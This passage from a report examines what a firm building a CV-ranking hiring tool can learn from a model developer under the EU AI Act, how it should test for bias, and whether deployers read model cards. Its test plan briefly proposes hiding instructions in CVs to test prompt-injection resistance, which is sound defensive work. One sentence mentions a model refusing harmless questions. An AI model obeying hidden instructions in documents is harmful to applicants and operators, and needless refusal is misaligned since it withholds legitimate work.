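| Supported languages | No | Yes | Often | If agreed |
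| General test scores | No | Catastrophic risks only | Yes | If agreed |
| Bias in the finished model | No | No | Sometimes | If agreed |
| Treatment of applicants' data | Only whether user data went into training | No | Rarely | Yes |
| **Which version** | | | | |
| Version name and release date | Yes | Yes | Yes | If agreed |
| **Which safeguards** | | | | |
| Known failures in ordinary use | No | No | Some | If agreed |
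| Resistance to hidden instructions | No | No | Sometimes | If agreed, in confidence |
| **What to tell clients and regulators** | | | | |
| The tool's error rate for each language and group | No | No | No | No; it appears nowhere |
| Logs from the developer's servers | No | No | No | If agreed |
| **When to retest** | | | | |
| Advance notice of changes and retirement | No | No | Rarely | If agreed |
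| Incidents in other customers' products | No | No | Rarely | If agreed |

If the developer has signed the EU code, the firm can ask for necessary information that is missing from the *Model Documentation Form*. Information about bias in a hiring tool should easily qualify.

For most other gaps, the firm depends on its contract. The European Commission's *Article 25* page reproduces the rule that the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't list that information.

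A neighbouring paragraph, as amended in July 2026, sets more specific duties for cases where one company turns another's finished AI system, such as a general office assistant, into a high-risk one. The original provider must then hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. On a plain reading, this doesn't cover a firm that builds a new system on a bare model. Such a firm could still copy the list into its contract with the developer, who would find it awkward to call those items unreasonable.

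Schnurr suggests further items, including what makes performance deteriorate, how it varies over time, and incidents in other products that use the same model. Suppliers could refuse requests that don't serve a specific legal duty. This is fair to a developer with thousands of customers, but a deployer may not know enough about the model to explain why it needs the information. The paper was published by CERRE, a think tank, and three of its members, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the project. Microsoft sells access to models, so it would benefit from limits on suppliers' duties.

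The developer of a complete AI system may not be able to avoid these duties just by excluding recruitment in its terms of use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as presuming that a broadly marketed system is meant for high-risk uses unless the provider excludes them clearly and consistently in all its documents.

The firm is in a weaker position if it uses the model through a cloud company, because it may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr proposes that each company pass information to its direct customer, which is more practical than asking the firm to find every supplier. The firm then relies on the cloud company to ask the developer the right questions.

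### Why a general score transfers poorly

The most important error rate is how often the model misjudges this firm's applicants, and no document or contract can provide it because the developer doesn't know it. The developer may have tested the model on CVs, but not with this firm's instructions, job descriptions and applicants. Although the CVs pass through its servers, it doesn't learn which applicants were well qualified or how recruiters used the scores.

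Even a change in the mix of applicants can make a published score misleading. For example, a model might pick the better of two applicants 95% of the time when their CVs are in English, but 80% when they are in Polish. If 90% of the comparisons in the developer's test use English CVs and 10% use Polish ones, the model will score 93.5%. At a firm where 30% of comparisons use English CVs and 70% use Polish ones, it would be right 84.5% of the time.

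Developer's score: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

Firm's score: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5%

The error rate rises from 6.5% to 15.5% even though the model and its accuracy in each language are unchanged. If the developer published a score for each language, the firm could calculate the new error rate itself. But the firm's own instructions to the model may change both scores, and nobody can predict how without running the tool.

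How recruiters use the ranking also affects the result. If they read only the ten highest-ranked applications, a small scoring error that moves someone from 9th place to 12th denies that person an interview, while the same error between 60th and 63rd place changes nothing. A benchmark that counts both errors equally is a poor measure of how many people the tool treats wrongly.

Schnurr notes that a provider can test its finished system independently, but that information about the model helps it find the cause of a weakness. If the tool ranks Polish applicants badly, a low score for Polish in the developer's published results would suggest a problem with the model, and a high score a problem with the firm's own instructions.

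### What the firm has to test itself

A reasonable test of the ranking tool could have six parts:

1. Collect several hundred applications in every language and type of job the tool will handle, and ask at least two experienced recruiters to judge them independently. Past hiring decisions are a poor answer key, because they may contain the bias the firm is looking for.
2. Run the applications through the complete tool, using the exact model version and instructions that clients will use, and calculate the error rate for each language and type of job.
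3. Run the same batch several times with the CVs in a different order, to see whether the scores depend on chance or position.
4. Make pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or another detail suggesting sex or ethnic origin, and compare their ranks.
5. Hide instructions in some of the CVs.
6. Watch recruiters use the tool, and record how often they overrule it.

The fourth part needs more pairs than the firm might expect. Even if changing the name doesn't affect the shortlist in any of 300 pairs, it could still do so in about 1% of cases, or up to 400 applicants a year for a tool that ranks 40,000.

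Pairs of invented CVs also miss bias that works through other details, such as career breaks or the school someone attended. To find it, the firm has to compare how often the tool shortlists real applicants from different groups, which may require sensitive data about them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases, so the firm would have to check that its test qualifies.

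The deployer should keep the test set private and rerun it whenever the model, the instructions or the kind of applicant changes. Running a small fixed sample every week could also reveal a change the developer didn't announce.

### What people ask for when they reuse models

Evidence on what firms like this one lack is thin, but there is a detailed study of open-source software. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Release to Adoption*, read 8,373 issue reports, the public messages in which people report faults or request help, from software projects on GitHub. They found 840 about reusing trained models, spread over 31 projects, and identified 915 separate challenges in them. Of these, 115 concerned information and documentation:

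| Type of request or complaint | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Guidance on how to do something | 61 |
| Missing, unclear or wrong documentation | 26 |
| Other information, such as training settings or scripts | 18 |
| Faulty or incomplete tutorials and demonstrations | 10 |

Most of these people wanted practical help, such as with using their own model in the software or fine-tuning it. Disclosure rules mostly cover other information. The closest match in the EU form is the description of the technical means for integrating a model.

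Many of the 115 challenges came from users of the finished software who were asking its makers for better instructions, so they aren't all failures by model developers. The sample also stops in July 2023 and includes several image and face-swapping tools, which have little in common with a hiring product. People file an issue after they have chosen a model and got stuck, so a firm that rejected a model because it couldn't find any bias results wouldn't appear in the data.

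Poor output accounted for 106 challenges, almost as many as documentation. Issues about performance and output quality stayed open for 79 days on average, longer than any other category. Banyongrakkul and colleagues didn't test whether better documentation would have shortened that time, but a firm with a list of known failures could at least tell whether the fault was in its own code.

### Explanations that pass through several companies

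A rejected job applicant may ask why a hiring tool ranked them so low. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a tool to study what happens when the answer depends on several companies' models. One service might turn a scanned CV into text, another might pick out the applicant's qualifications, and a third might predict how well the applicant would do the job.

The explanations they studied are numerical. Each estimates how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly, such as one more year of experience. The company at the end of the chain can't look inside the earlier models, so it multiplies its own estimates by those its suppliers provide. Every estimate contains some error, and multiplication can amplify it. For a simple chain of *d* models, the expected squared error of the final explanation has this upper limit:

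*C*^(*d* − 1) × *e* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d* − 2))

Here *e* is the error in the explanation of the first model, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and the quality of the estimates. If *C* is 2 and *e* and *K* are both 1, the limit is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 15 for four. Hopkins and colleagues describe this growth as exponential and show that the limit is tight. The growth is exponential only when *C* is greater than 1, so a chain with very accurate estimates could avoid it.

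They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data. As the chains grew longer and wider, the combined explanations differed more from those made with access to every model. Someone who followed a combined explanation would also consistently have had to change more to get a different result than someone whose explanation was made with full access. In the hiring case, an applicant might spend a year earning a certificate when a language course would have helped more.

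The simulations didn't use large language models or real applicants, and the theorem doesn't cover the short written reasons that the firm's tool displays. Those reasons have a different weakness, because a fluent one may not describe what affected the score. The firm can check both kinds of explanation by removing the certificate from a CV and running the whole tool again. Testing every detail this way takes many paid requests, but the chain is short because the tool relies on only one outside model, though adding another company's CV reader would lengthen it.

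### If the firm downloads the model instead

An open-weight model would solve several of these problems. The firm could keep one version as long as it liked, store the applicants' data and all the logs on its own machines, and run its tests without paying for each request. But the firm would have to secure the model, fix faults and build any filters that the developer would otherwise supply.

Getting information from the developer could be harder. If the model qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption, the developer doesn't have to give downstream providers any documentation. Article 25's requirement for a written agreement also has an open-source exception, but that exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the developer should in theory still have to help. Schnurr, however, would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. The firm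 may only have accepted a licence and downloaded a file, so on that view the developer would probably owe it nothing.

Fine-tuning the model on past applications could give the firm extra duties, but only above a threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses. The invented model in the EU form has 73 billion parameters and took 2.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each would need about 2.2 × 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original. The firm would remain the provider of the hiring tool without becoming the provider of a model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats these roles as separate.

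Even light fine-tuning can make the developer's bias results out of date. In a second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, and tried to make them fair to birds photographed against either land or water. Fine-tuning could undo the fairness of the original model. The more strongly they had enforced fairness in the original, the more accuracy they lost in making the fine-tuned model fair, even when the two stages used different definitions of fairness. Bird photographs differ greatly from job applications, but the firm still has good reason to repeat its own bias tests after fine-tuning, however good the original model's results were.

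## Do deployers read disclosures and act on them?

The firm building the hiring tool benefits from a model's documentation only if four things happen. Someone at the firm has to find the document. They have to understand it well enough to notice, for example, that the developer tested the model on English CVs but hardly at all on Polish ones. The firm then has to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done, such as choosing another model or having a recruiter check every Polish application. Finally, that change has to reduce the number of people the tool wrongly rejects.

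Researchers have counted downloads, watched analysts read model cards and asked programmers how they choose models. They know much less about whether disclosures lead to better products.

### New cards for 42 models

The closest thing to a test of whether documentation attracts users took place on Hugging Face in November 2022. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) first surveyed 74,970 models and found that 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

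| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

About one in six model cards had a section on the model's limitations. Sections on ethical considerations were rarer. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, read 378 cards from July 2022 and found such a section in only one (0.3%). Cards have since become more common. By 2025, 67% of models had one, with a median length of 238 words, according to Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

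In Liang and colleagues' survey, model cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, though Chae and colleagues found almost no link between downloads and the depth of popular models' cards in 2026. Good cards may attract users, but well-funded labs are also likely to produce both better models and better cards. To separate these two explanations, Liang and colleagues wrote cards for models that lacked them.

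The researchers picked 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all created in 2021 or 2022, that had either no model card or one of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the new cards, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged almost 600 words. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of November 7 and 16 a week later. As a control group, it randomly chose 92 models that met the same criteria and left their documentation unchanged. It then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the uploads.

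Downloads rise and fall for many reasons, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received cards. They first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average, so that every model starts at about 1, whether it has a thousand users or a million. In simplified form, their equation is:

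downloads = β₀ + β₁ × card + β₂ × after + β₃ × card × after

"Card" is 1 for the 42 models that received cards and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 for the weeks after the upload and 0 for the weeks before. β₀ is the comparison group's starting level, β₁ is any gap between the groups at the start, and β₂ is the comparison group's change over time. β₃ is the estimated effect of the cards, measured as the extra change in the models that received them. If the comparison models rose from 1.00 to 1.05 and the models with cards rose from 1.00 to 1.30, β₃ would be 0.25. This estimate is fair only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cards.

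The results differed between the two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the larger, earlier batch, downloads rose by 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) for models with new cards and by 2.4% for the comparison group, so the cards made no visible difference. Weighted by the number of models in each batch, the average rise across all 42 was about 12%.

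Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, because people download fewer models over a holiday. This explanation is weak, since Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within the three weeks after both uploads, and downloads in the earlier batch's comparison group went up. It is at least as plausible that downloads of a few of the 16 later models surged for reasons unrelated to their cards. The researchers accept that their sample was small and call for larger randomised studies.

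Even a clear rise in downloads would mainly be evidence of attention. A longer card gives search engines more text to index and makes a model look better maintained, so it could attract people who read almost none of it. Some of the most useful reading can also lower the download count, as when a company rejects a model after reading that it does badly in Polish.

### What readers take from a card

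*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing comprehension. The researchers asked 20 analysts who used machine learning at work, but had no degree-level training in it, to think aloud while reading a real Hugging Face card for a model that labels text as positive or negative. Almost half the analysts couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three others gave the right answer but weren't confident in it.

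Ordinary words also caused confusion. One analyst thought "bias" was a technical term for a model fitting its training data too closely, unrelated to discrimination. Such a reader could miss a warning about Polish applicants even if the developer had put it on the first page.

The analysts then tried an interactive card with a short summary, definitions, warnings and a way to test their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read. Everyone had seen the ordinary card first and then watched a demonstration of the new one, so practice and politeness may explain some of the improvement. Several of the helpful features, such as a plain statement of the model's purpose, don't need interactivity, and a developer could add them to a card in minutes. The analysts still struggled to act on information about ethics and unintended uses, and one asked how they were supposed to know what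 was unintended.

A later pilot, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), gathered feedback on another new format from 23 developers and academics. This feedback may help improve the design, but it is only preliminary evidence of how people would use the format at work.

Technical training doesn't guarantee careful reading either. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 16 people who had built and shared models received code and a model card that contradicted it in three places. The researchers asked them to improve the documentation but didn't mention the contradictions. The participants fixed 19 of a possible 48. Half of them used DocML, a tool that displays the standard headings of a model card and reminds people to fill in the empty ones. That group fixed nine contradictions,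 and the other fixed ten.

The tool seemed to affect what people wrote, since three of the eight who had it added ethical considerations and nobody in the other group did. But the participants were writing documentation under time pressure, so the errors they left are only indirect evidence of how a company would choose a model. Bhat and colleagues also point out that a lab is a poor place to study nudges, because they had just told both groups about model cards.

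A public buyer had similar problems with test scores. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how the city selects language models. The interviewees struggled to relate benchmark scores to their own projects, and even technical staff didn't know some of the best-known benchmarks. Interviewees also said that if they saw raw scores, they would be tempted to pick the top model and ignore others that might do the job equally well.

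The researchers responded by testing more than 30 models in Dutch and publishing an overview that rates their accuracy and honesty on a five-point scale. It includes closed models such as GPT-5, which customers can use but not download. The city could test those models' answers itself, but it couldn't measure the electricity they used on someone else's servers, so the overview shows a question mark for their energy use. Only the developer can supply such missing information. The overview should make models easier to compare, but it may not change which ones the city chooses.

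Readers also have good reason to be wary of a single score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published test results. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Chance or different test conditions could explain many of these differences, but a buyer who sees only the developer's figure cannot know that another tester got a different one. The researchers also interviewed 12 engineers, evaluators and policy specialists. All the policy specialists wanted clear takeaways, because people in their field have little time to piece together technical results.

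### How people choose a model

The best evidence that documentation affects decisions comes from a survey in April and May 2026, reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026). The respondents were 50 "producers", who publish models on Hugging Face, and 95 "consumers", who use those models in their own software. The questions included which information was critical when choosing a model.

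| Rated critical | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Benchmark or leaderboard results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Which model it was built from | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| A known organisation behind it | 9.8% | 12.5% |

Consumers rank documentation second, ahead of benchmark results. The percentages fit 19 of 40 producers and 27 of 72 consumers, so some people appear to have skipped the question. A ten-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that producers care about documentation more than consumers do. On a weighted score that also counts answers such as "very important", documentation does slightly better among consumers than among producers.

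When information is missing, consumers look for it in code repositories, research papers and online discussions. They also run small tests and ask other users, and one respondent asks an AI assistant as a last resort. If they still can't find what they need, some switch to a better-documented model or don't use the original in their real products. A developer can therefore lose users because of poor documentation. But this doesn't show that a candid section on limitations changes what readers do, since a user may abandon a model simply because nobody explained how to install it.

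Ajibode and colleagues also asked how easy it was to select a model. Forty percent of consumers found it easy and 8.6% found it hard. The researchers conclude that those who found it easy had developed effective workarounds, but some may instead have found the documentation good enough, and others may not have looked closely.

Producers and consumers also expect the same information in different places. For example, 65.0% of producers put test results in the README, while consumers most often expected them in the model card (37.7%). These are usually the same file on Hugging Face, which displays a model's README under the label "Model card", so some of this mismatch may be confusion over names. The disagreement about training settings looks more genuine, since most producers describe them in the README but many consumers want a separate file that their software can read.

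Many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of adaptations, and only 31.4% of consumers had managed to trace a model back beyond its immediate parent. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage". A company that finds its model refusing harmless questions can't tell whether the behavior came from the version it downloaded or from an ancestor with a different developer.

The survey has serious weaknesses. Only about 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers contacted took part, and people who care about documentation, or have suffered from the lack of it, were probably more likely to reply. Nearly half the invitations went unopened, which partly explains the low response rates but doesn't make the respondents more representative. The survey also relies on self-reports, and someone who calls documentation critical may still only skim it.

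The survey also covered only people who published or used downloadable models. A company that pays for a closed model can't look through the model's files for missing details, but it may have a contract and someone at the developer to ask.

For users of closed models, the most relevant study is *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, mostly through a developer's online interface. Their products included personalised maths stories for children and software that writes up medical consultations. These teams evaluate the whole product, often starting with what they call "vibe checks", in which someone tries it out and judges whether the answers seem right.

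Many of the teams interviewed collected plenty of test results but couldn't turn them into improvements. When the product gave a bad answer, they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in their instructions, the document search or the model. A list of the model's known failures could help, but the interviews were about evaluation and don't show how often these teams open a system card. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite an earlier study at Microsoft, where teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing. A team with an hour to spare may well learn more about its own product from 50 trial questions than from a 200-page document. That is a reasonable use of the time, though it could miss rare failures.

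There is little direct evidence about the other people involved in buying a closed model, such as procurement officers, lawyers and security teams. They may be the most careful readers, because they have to sign for the purchase. The Amsterdam interviews included managers and policymakers, but one city's staff are a poor guide to how a bank or hospital makes the same decision.

### The missing evidence on outcomes

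Sorted by the four things that have to happen, the studies leave one column completely empty.

| Study | Finding the document | Understanding it | Changing a decision | Better outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 42 new cards | Indirectly, through downloads | No | Partly, since downloading is a choice | No |
| Crisan and colleagues, 20 analysts | No, the researchers supplied the card | Yes | No | No |
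| *Human-aligned AI Model Cards*, 23 volunteers | No | Opinions only | No | No |
| Bhat and colleagues, 16 model builders | No | Indirectly, through uncorrected errors | No | No |
| Samson and colleagues, 18 city staff | Self-reported | Self-reported | Self-reported | No |
| Reuel and colleagues, 12 specialists | No | Self-reported | No | No |
| Ajibode and colleagues, 145 producers and consumers | Self-reported | No | Self-reported | No |
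| van der Maden and colleagues, 19 product builders | No | No | Self-reported, about tests rather than documents | No |

This gap has practical consequences, as a recent US decision about health software shows. From January 2025, certified health record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and how well it performed. The California Attorney General's Office compared the result to a nutrition label. These tools weren't foundation models, but the readers were professionals choosing and using someone else's AI, much like the firm with the hiring tool.

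In October 2026, the federal health IT office (ONC) abolished the model card requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the savings from the whole package, of which the model card was one part.

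A lack of demonstrated benefit is a weak reason to scrap a rule less than two years old, because there had been little time to demonstrate any. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that the rule was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records, and objects that the government was weakening oversight. But supporters of disclosure are also in a difficult position, because it is easy to add up the cost of producing a card and hard to show the benefit unless someone measures it.

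### What restaurants can teach AI developers

Economists have measured all four steps for a much simpler disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade, usually an A, B or C, near the entrance. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. For years, this was often cited as an example of disclosure improving public health.

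Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the last of those findings in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that a severe salmonella outbreak had pushed up hospital admissions in southern California before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. With better data, they found no evidence that the grades had reduced food poisoning. Diners may still have noticed the cards and chosen restaurants differently, but this apparently didn't reduce illness.

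The correction matters for AI because Liang and colleagues also compared changes in two groups. With this method, an unrelated event that affects one group more than the other can be mistaken for an effect of disclosure. The correction is also a reason not to treat a change in behaviour as proof of a better outcome.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared transparency policies in several fields and argued that disclosure works when it becomes part of the routines of the people who use it. They have to receive it when and where they make a decision, in a form they can use quickly, and the disclosing organisations have to notice and respond to users' choices. The Los Angeles grades were one of the book's leading examples, so the 2019 study somewhat weakens its evidence, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is mainly about what gets people to act on information.

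In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure regularly fails in areas such as lending, medicine and online contracts, because people don't read it, don't understand it or can't use it to make a better choice. They say lawmakers tend to respond by requiring more disclosure. Their main examples are ordinary people facing complicated decisions they rarely make. A bank that evaluates new AI models every few months is in a better position to understand and use what developers disclose.

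| Condition | Diner outside a restaurant | Company choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Information is there at the moment of choice | Yes, near the door | Sometimes, if someone looks for it |
| Options are easy to compare | Yes, by letter | No, developers use different formats and tests |
| An independent party produced it | Yes, a public inspector | Usually not |
| The reader suffers if the choice is bad | Yes | Partly, but applicants or pupils may suffer more |
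| Switching is easy | Yes | At first, but less so once the product is built |
| The reader has expertise | Needs very little | Varies widely |
| The reader chooses repeatedly | Yes | Often, because new models come out every few months |

Large deployers meet several of these conditions. They can pay specialists to read a system card, ask the developer questions and write the answers into a contract. Legal duties can also create the kind of routine that Fung, Graham and Weil describe. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, the firm with the hiring tool will have to complete its own technical documentation, which will give its staff a reason to look up the model's limitations. Small deployers are much more like the consumers Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. A company with five staff may have nobody who knows what a benchmark measures, and it may use a dozen other services, each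 with its own long document.

The most worrying difference is who suffers. A diner who ignores a C grade risks their own health, but when a recruiter ignores a warning about Polish CVs, the risk falls on the applicants, and the recruiter may never learn which good ones the tool rejected. Expertise doesn't solve this, because a company can understand a limitation and still decide that fixing it isn't worth the money.

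Not every deployer has to read the original document. Amsterdam's staff, for example, don't have to study 30 model cards now that their colleagues have produced an overview. Having a few capable readers explain disclosures to everyone else could do more good than persuading thousands of companies to read a system card. But those readers could only pass on what they could test themselves or what developers had disclosed.

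### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would follow real companies from the document to the finished product. Researchers could work with a cloud marketplace, where companies choose between models from several developers, and recruit teams that were about to build the same kind of product, such as a tool for sorting customer complaints. Each team would first record which model it expected to use, which safeguards it planned and when it intended to retest. The researchers would then randomly divide the teams into three groups:

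1. Teams in the comparison group see the existing documentation.
2. Teams in the disclosure group also see a two-page sheet with results for each language, known failures and a suggested check for each failure.
3. Teams in the placebo group see a sheet of the same length and design about prices and features.

The placebo group would separate the effect of the information about failures from the effect of attention or polish, which Liang and colleagues couldn't do. If the placebo sheet had the same effect as the sheet describing failures, teams would not be responding to that information. No team would receive less information than it does today, which avoids the ethical problem of hiding a known fault.

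To see whether teams find the sheet, the researchers would put it on the model's usual page, without emailing anyone, and record who opened it. They would test understanding with a few factual questions, including whether a listed failure was relevant to the team's own product. To measure decisions, they would compare each team's actual model, safeguards and tests with its original plan. Six months later, evaluators who didn't know which group each team was in would run the same private set of complaints through every finished product and count the errors.

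Such a study is hard to run because it needs many teams. Suppose 20% of teams would add a safeguard against a known failure without the sheet, and 35% would with it. The study would need about 140 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

A study would need many more teams to detect better outcomes than to detect changed decisions. If the safeguard cuts a product's error rate from 15% to 10%, but only an extra 15% of teams add it, the group's average error rate falls by just 0.75 percentage points (0.15 × 5). If error rates across products have a standard deviation of about 5 points, the study would need roughly 700 teams in each group. It would be easier to measure decisions in the marketplace and test the safeguard separately by running the same products with and without it. Multiplying the increase in adoption by the reduction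 in error rate gives an estimate of the overall benefit, provided the safeguard works about as well for the teams the sheet persuades as it does in the test.

Getting access to companies would be difficult but possible. *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024) draws on interviews with 71 practitioners, including members of legal and risk teams, in ten organisations that develop, deploy or use language models. The marketplace's owner shouldn't control publication of the results, especially if it sells its own models.

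Disclosure rules may also lead developers to fix weaknesses they would be embarrassed to disclose, but an experiment on readers would miss this benefit. To detect it, researchers would have to compare models from before and after a rule took effect, using tests that the developers couldn't prepare for, and include similar developers that the rule didn't cover. When the American health rule's model card requirement disappears, some software companies may keep publishing the cards voluntarily while others stop, and researchers could track whether the quality of their tools diverges. The companies that continue would probably have been more careful to begin with, so researchers would need to measure every tool before the requirement ends.
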